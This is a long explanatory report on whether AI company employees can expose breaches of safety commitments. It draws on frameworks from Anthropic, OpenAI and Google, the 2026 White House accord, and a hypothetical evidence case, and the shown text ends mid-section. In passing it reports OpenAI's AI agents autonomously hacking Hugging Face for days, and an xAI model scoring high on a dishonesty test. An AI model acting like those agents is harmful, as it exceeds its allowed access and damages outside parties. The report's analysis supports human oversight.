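# Employee whistleblowing as a check on AI companies' safety commitments

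## What AI companies have promised and why employees are the ones who know

Employee whistleblowing in the AI industry is the reporting of dangerous or wrongful conduct at an AI company by people who work there or used to. Much of it concerns safety commitments, which are a company's public promises about the safety of its AI systems. The companies that train the most capable systems, called frontier models, have told the public how they will test them, how they will protect them from theft and when they will hold them back. A company is in noncompliance when it breaks a commitment that is in force, but not when it lawfully changes the commitment and then follows the new text.

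Outsiders have trouble telling whether an AI company keeps its safety commitments. A finished model looks the same if engineers skipped a test, and the people chatting with it have no way to notice if a safeguard is off for months. The case for whistleblowing as a check on AI companies starts from the fact that the staff who run the tests and operate the safeguards know when these things happen.

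### The commitments in force in late 2026

The most detailed promises are in the companies' safety frameworks. These documents set out danger thresholds, such as a model's ability to give real help to someone building a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will have in place when a model reaches them. The idea dates from 2023 and came partly from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of METR's collaborators recalls the reasoning that once a company has put in writing that capability X is unsafe without safeguard Y, it has a reason to get Y ready quickly.

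Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such document, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (Anthropic, 2025) still described it as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) presented the new text as a "voluntary framework". Under it, the company publishes a roadmap of planned safety work and a series of Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. Researchers at GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance, were cautiously positive in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They preferred honesty about constraints to promises that nobody would follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.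 Anthropic lists version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, as current, alongside a separate policy for staff who want to report noncompliance.

OpenAI has had a Preparedness Framework since December 2023. Its April 2025 revision separated "High" from "Critical" capability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, uses "critical capability levels", each of which calls for measures against theft and misuse of the model.

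Also in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that the British and South Korean governments hosted in Seoul. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below certain thresholds. The companies choose those thresholds themselves, and they agreed to no penalty for exceeding them.

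The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

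1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, in training and in use, and should keep it from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives everyone's reports and oversees the repairs.

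Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirement. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised them before. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety.

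The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the signatories met the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, with minimum internal standards for those controls to follow by 31 January 2027. The deadline for the board committees is less firm. The companies "will aim" to have them meet by 31 January, according to the White House statement that Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Laws in California and the European Union now make some safety promises legal duties, but the accord and the Seoul text depend on the signatories keeping their word.

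### What counts as whistleblowing

Under the standard academic definition, from Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), current or former members of an organisation are whistleblowing when they disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to people or bodies that may be able to do something about them.

"Illegitimate" is the important word for AI companies, since breaking a voluntary promise may not be illegal. Near and Miceli take the term from the sociologist Max Weber. In this sense, a practice is legitimate if members and society accept that the organisation has the authority to engage in it. A company that announces a safeguard and quietly leaves it off can fail that test without breaking the law. Someone who merely dislikes a legitimate decision and suggests a better one is dissenting, but not whistleblowing. An engineer who thinks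 a company's new safety framework is too weak may only be dissenting in this way.

A whistleblower in this sense lacks the authority to stop the practice. The term therefore excludes chief executives but includes people whose job is to report problems. Near and Miceli mention internal auditors, who may have an official duty to speak but face unofficial pressure to keep quiet. The monitoring teams that the White House accord calls for will be in much the same position.

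*Social Media as a Form of Virtual Whistleblowing* argues that the definition of whistleblowing is too narrow, because customers, vendors and external auditors witness wrongdoing too. Its example is food fraud in Indonesia, which a shopper can notice and report. The argument is weaker for an AI company's safety work, most of which customers never see.

Employees can raise concerns in three ways. Internal reporting goes to the company's managers, compliance staff, hotline or board, external reporting goes to a government authority or legislature, and public disclosure goes to the press or the public. Scholars have disagreed about whether internal complaints count as whistleblowing. Near and Miceli include them, arguing that telling anyone may be threatening enough because it shows that somebody knows about the practice and intends to stop it.

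It is not always clear whether a report is internal or external. *Whistleblowing as an anti-corruption strategy in health and pharmaceutical organizations* describes Gavi, the vaccine alliance, whose investigation unit takes reports and sits outside the reporter's chain of command but is still part of Gavi. Third-party evaluators, outside organisations that AI companies let test their models or examine their practices, are a harder case. One person may describe an employee's conversation with an evaluator as assigned work, and another may call it a leak. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 dispute the company's account on this point.

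Near and Miceli break whistleblowing into four decisions. The observer judges whether a practice is wrong, then decides whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop the practice, then whether to punish the person who reported it. The cycle can start again, for instance when an employee's internal report fails and they go to the press, or when they report the retaliation.

### Four ways to find out whether a company kept its promise

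Employees are one of several sources of information about whether AI companies keep their safety commitments. The others differ from employees in what they can observe and in how much the company controls what they see.

| Source | What it can see | Who controls the access |
|---|---|---|
| Company self-report | Potentially everything the company records | The company, which decides what to look for, publish and redact |
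| Third-party evaluator | The models, documents and staff that the company makes available | The company, by contract |
| Government inspection | What the company hands over, or what the law lets officials demand | The company where review is voluntary, the law where it is not |
| Employee | The daily work of one team, including tests and safeguards that never happened | The company controls access to files; the employee decides whether to speak |

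Self-reports can reveal embarrassing facts that no outsider would have found. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters against bioweapon requests had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that the gap lasted eleven months and that the company downgraded a verdict from its own February report because of what it had learned. But the disclosure came late, and readers had to take Anthropic's word for the extent of the problem. GovAI's researchers had said in February's debate over the new policy that Risk Reports add transparency but still depend largely on self-reporting.

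An external evaluator brings independent judgment and often experience of several companies, which few employees have. But evaluators depend on the company for access. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic sets its own rules for how it selects external reviewers and what access they get. The auditors under the White House accord will likewise be contractors of the firms they audit. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a great idea" to give evaluators "employee-like access". Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), who advocate for AI whistleblowers, argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that under a voluntary regime a company shares what it wants and hides the rest. Still, a company can withdraw even generous access after granting it.

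American officials mostly see models shortly before release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviews them under voluntary agreements with several companies. An executive order asks companies to share models up to 30 days before launch and explicitly says it does not require licensing, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). Testing a nearly finished model can reveal what it is capable of, but it reveals much less about whether the company secured the model during training or who overruled whom about the results. The public may not learn what officials learn. When the White House discussed a framework for such reviews with the companies in August, it had no plan to publish the details, as SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported.

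Sometimes the victim of a safety failure makes it public. Turner, Scorah and Koch recall that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. But many broken promises would have no outside victim, at least at first. For example, nobody outside Anthropic was in a position to complain about a filter that was off in exchanges with its contractors. Even fewer people know what staff said beforehand. On the day of the accord, Basu notes, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An evaluator could not have learned this by testing the models.

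### The argument for relying on employees

The best-known statement of the argument is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter published on 4 June 2024. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed it, eleven of them from OpenAI, and the eminent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. Its case for relying on employees has four premises, and each could be false even if the others are true.

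The Right to Warn signatories said that AI companies know much that the public doesn't about what their systems can do, how well their protections work and how large the various risks are. They also said the companies had only weak obligations to share any of this with governments, and none to share it with civil society. New laws and published risk reports have made this less broadly true than it was in 2024. Occasionally, a commitment's published text and a release date are also enough to show whether a company broke it, without inside information.

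The signatories wrote that as long as effective government oversight is missing, current and former employees are "among the few people" who can hold the companies to account. Employees have inside knowledge, but they don't know everything that happens at their company. An engineer may know that one test never ran but not that another team ran a better one. How well employees can hold companies to account therefore depends on what evidence they have and how much of it they can interpret correctly.

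**Companies have reasons not to volunteer the facts.** The letter cites "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and its signatories doubted that special corporate structures would overcome them. OpenAI's slowness over the Hugging Face hack is consistent with this, though Anthropic's disclosure about its filters shows that companies sometimes volunteer information despite these incentives. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, accepts in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that companies also have a legitimate interest in confidentiality, above all for information that would let a rival copy their systems. But he objects that "confidential" can cover every nonpublic fact about a company, including a conversation that reveals nothing about its technology. Internal reporting tests whether companies will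 volunteer the facts, because a company that learns of a failure from its own staff can correct it and tell the public, or do neither.

**Employees will speak if it is safe.** The signatories said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be at fault. They added that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI, which is some evidence that they were afraid.

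They asked the companies to accept four principles, and Saunders explains which information each one covers:

- Companies should neither use non-disparagement agreements, in which a person promises not to criticise the company, to silence concerns about risk, nor retaliate by touching pay or shares that someone has already earned. This protects opinions and facts that are already public.
- Companies should provide a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Here an employee may pass on confidential information, since the recipients must protect it.
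- Companies should support open criticism, in public too, as long as employees keep trade secrets and other intellectual property out of it.
- Companies should not retaliate against someone who takes confidential information about a risk to the public after other processes have failed.

The last of these is the most contentious, and the signatories qualified it. They agreed that employees should first use an adequate anonymous channel once one exists, and should never release more information than necessary. Saunders imagines a company with a 30-day limit for answering a concern. He thinks an employee who hears nothing in that time and then speaks to a reporter, keeping confidential details to a minimum, has acted properly, but one who ignores the channel and posts intellectual property online has not. He is equally critical of a hotline that leads to a single board member who can identify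 the caller.

Safety from retaliation may not be enough to make people talk. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of American federal employees in which about 80 per cent of respondents named the prospect of achieving something as one of their two main reasons for reporting, while about 40 per cent named protection from retaliation. Federal employees in 1981 are not closely comparable to AI engineers, but the result suggests that employees will speak if it is safe and they expect somebody to act. Whistleblower law, confidentiality rules and the treatment of people who have spoken out help show whether it is safe, and the record of insider reporting in other industries helps show whether anybody acts. A check of a particular company's reporting system has to cover both.

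## Deciding whether a commitment has been broken

An employee who suspects that an AI company has broken a safety commitment first has to find out what the company promised. Five situations lead to much the same complaint, that the company isn't doing what it said it would, but each requires different proof.

| Situation | What a reporter would have to show |
|---|---|
| The company did not keep a clear promise | The text in force on the date, and conduct that does not fit it |
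| The company read an ambiguous promise narrowly | That the reading does not fit the text, or that staff read it differently before it became inconvenient |
| The company weakened the promise before it acted | That the conduct came before the change took effect, or that the company skipped its own procedure for changes |
| The company made a false public statement about its compliance | The statement and the facts at the time; to call it a lie, also that somebody knew |
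| The company never made a promise about the danger | The danger itself, because there is no breach to prove |

### The 20 per cent that nobody defined

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and it disbanded the team ten months later. OpenAI had promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where compute means the processing power of its specialised chips. The promise looks clear because it gives a number, a baseline and a period.

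Six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing power, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). But one of them added that nobody had explained how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very few chips in the first year and still been on schedule.

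OpenAI did not comment to Kahn. A group of senators then asked the company, in a letter from the Office of Senator Schatz, to describe how it was keeping the promise or else state the percentage it was actually giving. OpenAI replied that it would keep the commitment, which BNN Bloomberg (2024) described as 20 per cent for safety-related research over multiple years. It also said the commitment had always meant safety work across the company, not one team's budget. But Saunders (2024), a former employee, told the Senate in September that the team's leaders had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed".

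OpenAI's reply makes a breach much harder to show. *The New Yorker* later found that Superalignment had received 1 to 2 per cent of the company's compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety*. This fits what Kahn's sources said, but it doesn't refute a claim about the whole company. To refute that claim, someone would need to know the total compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and which projects the company counts as safety research. They would also have to account for the four-year period, which runs until July 2027.

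A breach is easier to establish when the commitment names a test and sets a numerical limit. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 per cent. Gallagher of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI said the limit did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding agents do. Unless the framework of that date exempted coding models, this looks like a plain breach. Someone reporting it would need only the framework, the score and the release date.

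### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when the company uses a model with that rating internally on a large scale. A misaligned model is one that works against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, and so had broken both its own promise and California law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the allegation and OpenAI's reply that it was confident it had complied.

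OpenAI had set out its defence in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. It wrote that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this.

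The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in OpenAI's framework, in the table column that explains the risk. The next column, which lists the safeguards, has no such condition. OpenAI's reading has some support, because a safeguard is meant to address the risk described beside it. But OpenAI included other conditions in the safeguards column, such as "for external deployment", and could have added this one. On a plain reading, the Midas Project has the stronger argument.

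OpenAI's reading also depends on the model having lacked autonomy, and the evidence for that was thin. In the system card, the company acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also reported that US government testers had seen the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of work. However, OpenAI wasn't sure that the model was High and had applied the rating as a precaution. If critics hold a company to every consequence of a cautious rating, it may rate its next model less cautiously.

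An employee could help most here by reporting how staff read the clause before the release. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. If its safety staff had planned the safeguards for months and dropped them when they weren't ready, the narrow reading was an excuse. If staff had always worked on the narrow reading, OpenAI drafted the clause badly.

The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The question of whether OpenAI had broken a commitment came up again in July, after its models hacked Hugging Face, reportedly working on their own for days. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since opened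 an investigation of the hack, according to a Politico report relayed by Shopifreaks in *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI had promised in February to clarify the framework, and in August it again promised to revise it.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if a model reached a danger threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Gallagher quotes two explanations from inside the company. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told *Time* that Anthropic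 could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Karnofsky's point deserves some weight because a company that must stop work whenever it finds a model dangerous has a strong reason not to find it dangerous. Outsiders would also have more trouble detecting a biased finding than an open change of policy. Gallagher instead concludes that the old policy failed because it bound only Anthropic.

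As long as Anthropic follows the current version of its policy, an employee who thinks that version is reckless has no noncompliance to report. But the earlier version still applies to what the company did before the change. If Anthropic had trained a model in 2025 without a safeguard that the policy then required, that would still be a breach, even though the policy has since been rewritten.

A company can also break its own rules for changing its commitments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations, requires it to publish material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days. California law also sets a 30-day limit, according to the National Law Review. Because OpenAI's deadline runs from the date of the update, the copy on its website could be up to a month out of date, and an outsider could accuse the company of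 breaking a rule it had already replaced.

A company can drop a promise from one document while keeping it in another. The Seoul commitments, for example, still include Anthropic's promise to hold back models that exceed its risk thresholds. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher found this framework much thinner than the scaling policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. On that account, the framework did not include the promise to pause.

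### False statements about compliance

A company that is free to skip a test still does wrong if it tells the public it ran it. The best candidate for such a case involves Google. The company has promised new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

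The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had done further evaluations and that these had confirmed Deep Think's safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along. If so, the spokesperson's first answer was false. Gallagher is inferring this from a jump in scores and a release date, but an engineer on the product would know which model it used.

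OpenAI's assurance in 2024 that it was upholding the 20 per cent promise may have been another false statement, but only the company-wide figure would show it. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex is a weaker example. OpenAI wrote in the card's introduction that the High rating was "activating the associated safeguards", which would have misled anyone who read no further. Much later in the same document, OpenAI explained why it did not think the misalignment safeguards were necessary.

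### Dangers without a promise

In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI's safety team had sped through the tests meant to keep its GPT-4o model from causing catastrophic harm, as Senator Chuck Grassley recounted in a letter to the company. The Decoder reported that the tests took one week. A rushed test breaks a promise to test only if the promise set a minimum time or named a test that the team left out. Staff who worked through that week may feel sure that OpenAI broke a promise even if it did not.

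The framework OpenAI adopted the following April has no minimum time either. It relies heavily on automated tests, which the company says suit a faster pace of releases. After new reports that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews short, its head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder. He may well be right, since a fast automated test can be more thorough than a slow manual one. An employee worried about shortened reviews would do better to report what the tests missed than how long they took.

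Mass manipulation is a simpler case. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. OpenAI said the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that it would rely on usage rules and investigations of misuse instead. "Harmful manipulation" returned in the *Frontier Governance Framework* of 2026, but OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and has set no risk tiers for it. An employee who found that a model was alarmingly good at swaying voters would have a serious concern, but would struggle to find a threshold in either document that the model had crossed.

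### Wording that a company can break

Clauses in OpenAI's current documents range from easy to nearly impossible to check against events. Several of the firmer ones come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which describes the controls the company introduced after the Hugging Face hack.

| Wording | Source | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
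| "Prior to deployment, every covered model undergoes the suite of Scalable Evaluations" | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A release before the tests were complete |
| "must authenticate using multi-factor authentication" | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | One employee who logs in with only a password |
| "required for all RL training and evaluations involving tools" (of monitoring) | OpenAI, August 2026 post | One such run on a covered model without monitoring |
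| "published within 30 days of the update" | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | No changelog on day 31 |
| "We aim to issue an alert within 30 minutes" | OpenAI, August 2026 post | Little, since a late alert is only a missed aim |
| "appropriate safety mitigations" | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Almost nothing short of having no mitigations |
| "Updates will also occur as needed" | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Almost nothing, because the company decides what it needs |

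Much of the softest wording is in the document OpenAI wrote for regulators. When it published that document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond what the law requires. A company can therefore break its stricter commitments without necessarily breaking the law, which matters when someone reports to an authority.

A company can have honest reasons for vague wording. OpenAI notes that many safeguard techniques "require further research", and a fixed list could soon be out of date. But vague wording means nobody can say when the company has done enough. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reader of the 2025 text liked the direction of the safeguards against misuse but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

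Even a strictly worded commitment can depend on the company's own judgment. OpenAI has promised to "halt further development" if a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. Several experts told Nolan in July that the models behind the Hugging Face hack seemed to have reached Critical, though Johnston conceded that "of all severity levels" was open to dispute. OpenAI did not answer whether the models had reached Critical, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers.

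The same clause came up again over OpenAI's next model, Astra, which the company says played no part in the hack. The dates matter:

- On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).
- By 18 August it had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run, while smaller-scale training continued.
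- On 28 August it restarted the large run under new security requirements.
- On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level, and in the same announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), judged the safeguards sufficient for release.
- On 3 September it released the model, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records.

This is not obviously a breach, because OpenAI slowed down before it was certain and spent heavily on new controls. But its duty to halt depends on its own finding, and OpenAI made the formal finding four days after the large run had restarted. To show noncompliance, a reporter would have to know when the people responsible first concluded that Astra was Critical, and whether they had specified the safeguards by then.

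### When executives can approve exceptions

If OpenAI's chief executive released a model against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, the committee of company leaders that oversees the Preparedness Framework, the release would probably not violate the framework, though an engineer who learned of it might think it obviously did. Under the framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks", and may decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and the board can reverse it, but the framework does not require either to approve it first.

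Under a clause like this, noncompliance is mostly procedural. The company would be in breach if nobody wrote the required report on the safeguards, or if a product manager with no delegated authority made the decision. The framework also states that High models "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, so the engineer could still argue that the executive's discretion has a limit, although the executive also judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

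Another exception has conditions that outsiders can partly check. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. An employee who knows that the company lowered a safeguard on these grounds and can find no public acknowledgement has a much stronger case than one who thinks the safeguard is too weak.

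### A short decision procedure

1. **Find the text that was in force on the date.** Compare the date of the conduct with the dates on which the company changed its framework, and check for recent changes that it has not yet published. Look at its other promises as well, including blog posts and international commitments.
2. **Work out what the text required.** "Must", "will" and "require" usually create a duty, while "may", "aim" and "expect" usually don't. If the duty starts only when the company makes a finding, establish whether and when it made one.
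3. **Establish who had the duty.** Check that the clause covers the model and the way the company was using it, and which person or body had to act. Under OpenAI's legal framework, for example, one company is responsible for compliance in the United States and another in the European Union.
4. **Check whether somebody recorded an exception.** At OpenAI, employees may request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. If a person with the authority to do so approved an exception and met its conditions, the employee disagrees with a decision. If not, and the text did require something that the company failed to do, the employee has found noncompliance.

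## What evidence employees hold

Showing that a company broke a commitment requires evidence of what it did as well as what it promised. AI companies record much of their work as they do it, and each type of commitment produces different records. Companies rarely publish who can open which records, so the last column of this table is partly an inference from job roles.

| Commitment | Records that could show noncompliance | Staff who usually see them |
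|---|---|---|
| Capability tests before release | Dated test results, the report on the model's capabilities, the launch approval | Evaluation engineers see the results; safety committee members see the report; product managers and executives see the approval |
| Safeguards at a threshold | The report on the safeguards, the change history of filters and monitors, safety committee minutes, the written reasons for accepting a risk | Safeguard engineers see the change history; committee members and executives see the rest |
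| Security of model weights (the files that make up a trained model) | Access logs, lists of permissions, approvals for individual requests | Security and infrastructure engineers |
| Resources for safety work | Computing allocations and actual use, refused requests for chips, headcount | Finance staff and computing planners see the totals; team leads see their own share |
| Incident disclosure | Incident tickets, the analysis of the cause, legal advice on whether to notify an authority | Response engineers see the tickets; lawyers and compliance staff see the advice |
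| Limits on internal use | Usage logs of internal tools, the approval for staff use, records of which runs had monitoring | Infrastructure engineers and the model's users; managers see the approval |

Some of these records should exist, according to the companies themselves. OpenAI has committed to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its reasons. If one of those conditions occurred and the company did nothing, an employee who had read the document would have a much stronger case than a colleague who only thought the model was dangerous. OpenAI investigates the cause of an incident, but it conducts a retrospective, a review of the lessons learned, only "if needed", so a missing retrospective proves little.

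Dates can prove that a company broke a commitment, but not how much the breach mattered. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days past the three-month interval set by its policy. It also disclosed that some of the tests hadn't used basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step, a gap it had noted in an internal report. The delay is easier to prove, but the weak tests are more serious, because a company that underestimates a model may not apply the safeguards the model needs. Anthropic considered the risk from both to be low.

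Records of resources need more interpretation. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and given the work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team and said the research leaders for the main risks all reported to its head of safety, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Both accounts may describe the same reporting structure. To find out whether the work had shrunk, someone would have to compare headcount and computing use before and after the change, but a member of one affected team would probably know only that team's figures.

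### Why one person rarely has the whole proof

AI companies restrict what their staff can see, with good reason, since anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. In its 2024 security plans, Anthropic described several clearance levels, separate permissions for each role and research tools that give no direct access to the weights. This practice, which security specialists call compartmentalisation, limits the damage that an intruder or a disloyal employee can do, but honest employees also see less as a result.

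The decision process splits the evidence further. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to release. An engineer who ran a worrying test may not know that the group discussed the result and ordered another test, while an executive may read that the model stayed below the threshold without learning that half the test runs crashed. The summary that OpenAI employees can request would help the engineer somewhat, but it would probably leave out the crashes too.

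The number of witnesses depends on the type of violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies which staff would know if a country or company broke rules on large-scale AI development. If a developer misreports how it trained or tested a model, the potential witnesses are mainly the researchers who worked on it and the officials who ordered the deception. If it secretly uses a known data centre, the staff who manage the computers may notice as well. A hidden data centre would also involve builders, chip suppliers, maintenance crews, and finance and legal staff.

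Most of the commitments in AI companies' safety frameworks are closer to the first case. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, but most people who help to build a model have nothing to do with its safety tests. If one of those tests were never run, perhaps a dozen people would know.

Some evidence suggests that insiders hold more than fragments of information. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers whistleblowers from 15 industries in cases from 1978 to 2020. At least 90 per cent of them knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, and about 80 per cent of the insiders among them were executives or mid-level employees.

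I would not lean on that figure too heavily for AI companies. 

Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, so the sample leaves out people who saw one suspicious record, could not make sense of it and kept quiet. Knowing the general nature of a fraud is also easier than proving each part of it. In the cases with a known end date, the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years. An employee has much less time to work out that the company skipped a test in the week before a launch.

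### A hypothetical case with four records

The following example is hypothetical. A company's safety framework, in force since 1 January 2026, requires it to complete 100 hacking tests on a new model before staff use the model for internal work. Staff start using a model called Heron on Monday 9 March. An engineer on the testing team thinks the tests were still running that day.

**The test log** records that this run started on 2 March and ended on 20 March, so it was incomplete on 9 March. However, another team may have finished an earlier run on the same version of Heron. The head of evaluations approves every run and can confirm that there was no other.

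**The usage log** shows that 140 product engineers sent requests to "heron", beginning on 9 March. The name may still have pointed to the previous model, though, as sometimes happens when engineers prepare a switch in advance. The infrastructure engineer who made the switch can confirm that it took effect that morning.

**The launch approval**, which a vice-president signed on 6 March, has a tick beside "evaluations complete". It shows that the company approved internal use and recorded the tests as finished when they weren't. The vice-president may have honestly relied on a mistaken summary, which would not excuse the breach but would mean that the vice-president had not lied. The project manager who briefed the vice-president can say whether the briefing mentioned the unfinished tests.

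The safety committee's minutes of 5 March read "22 of 100 tests complete, remainder to follow". They show that the committee knew about the gap four days before staff began using Heron. But the committee can grant written exceptions under the framework, and may have done so after the meeting. The committee's secretary, who files the exceptions, can confirm that it did not.

Together, the four records and four witnesses show noncompliance. Any of the witnesses could also clear the company, for example if the head of evaluations produced a complete run from February. The engineer doesn't have to question them all. It is safer to name the likely witnesses in the report and leave the interviews to an investigator, because asking around would reveal the suspicion to people who may be involved. Opening the committee's files without permission could also break the company's access rules.

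### Reasonable belief is enough to report

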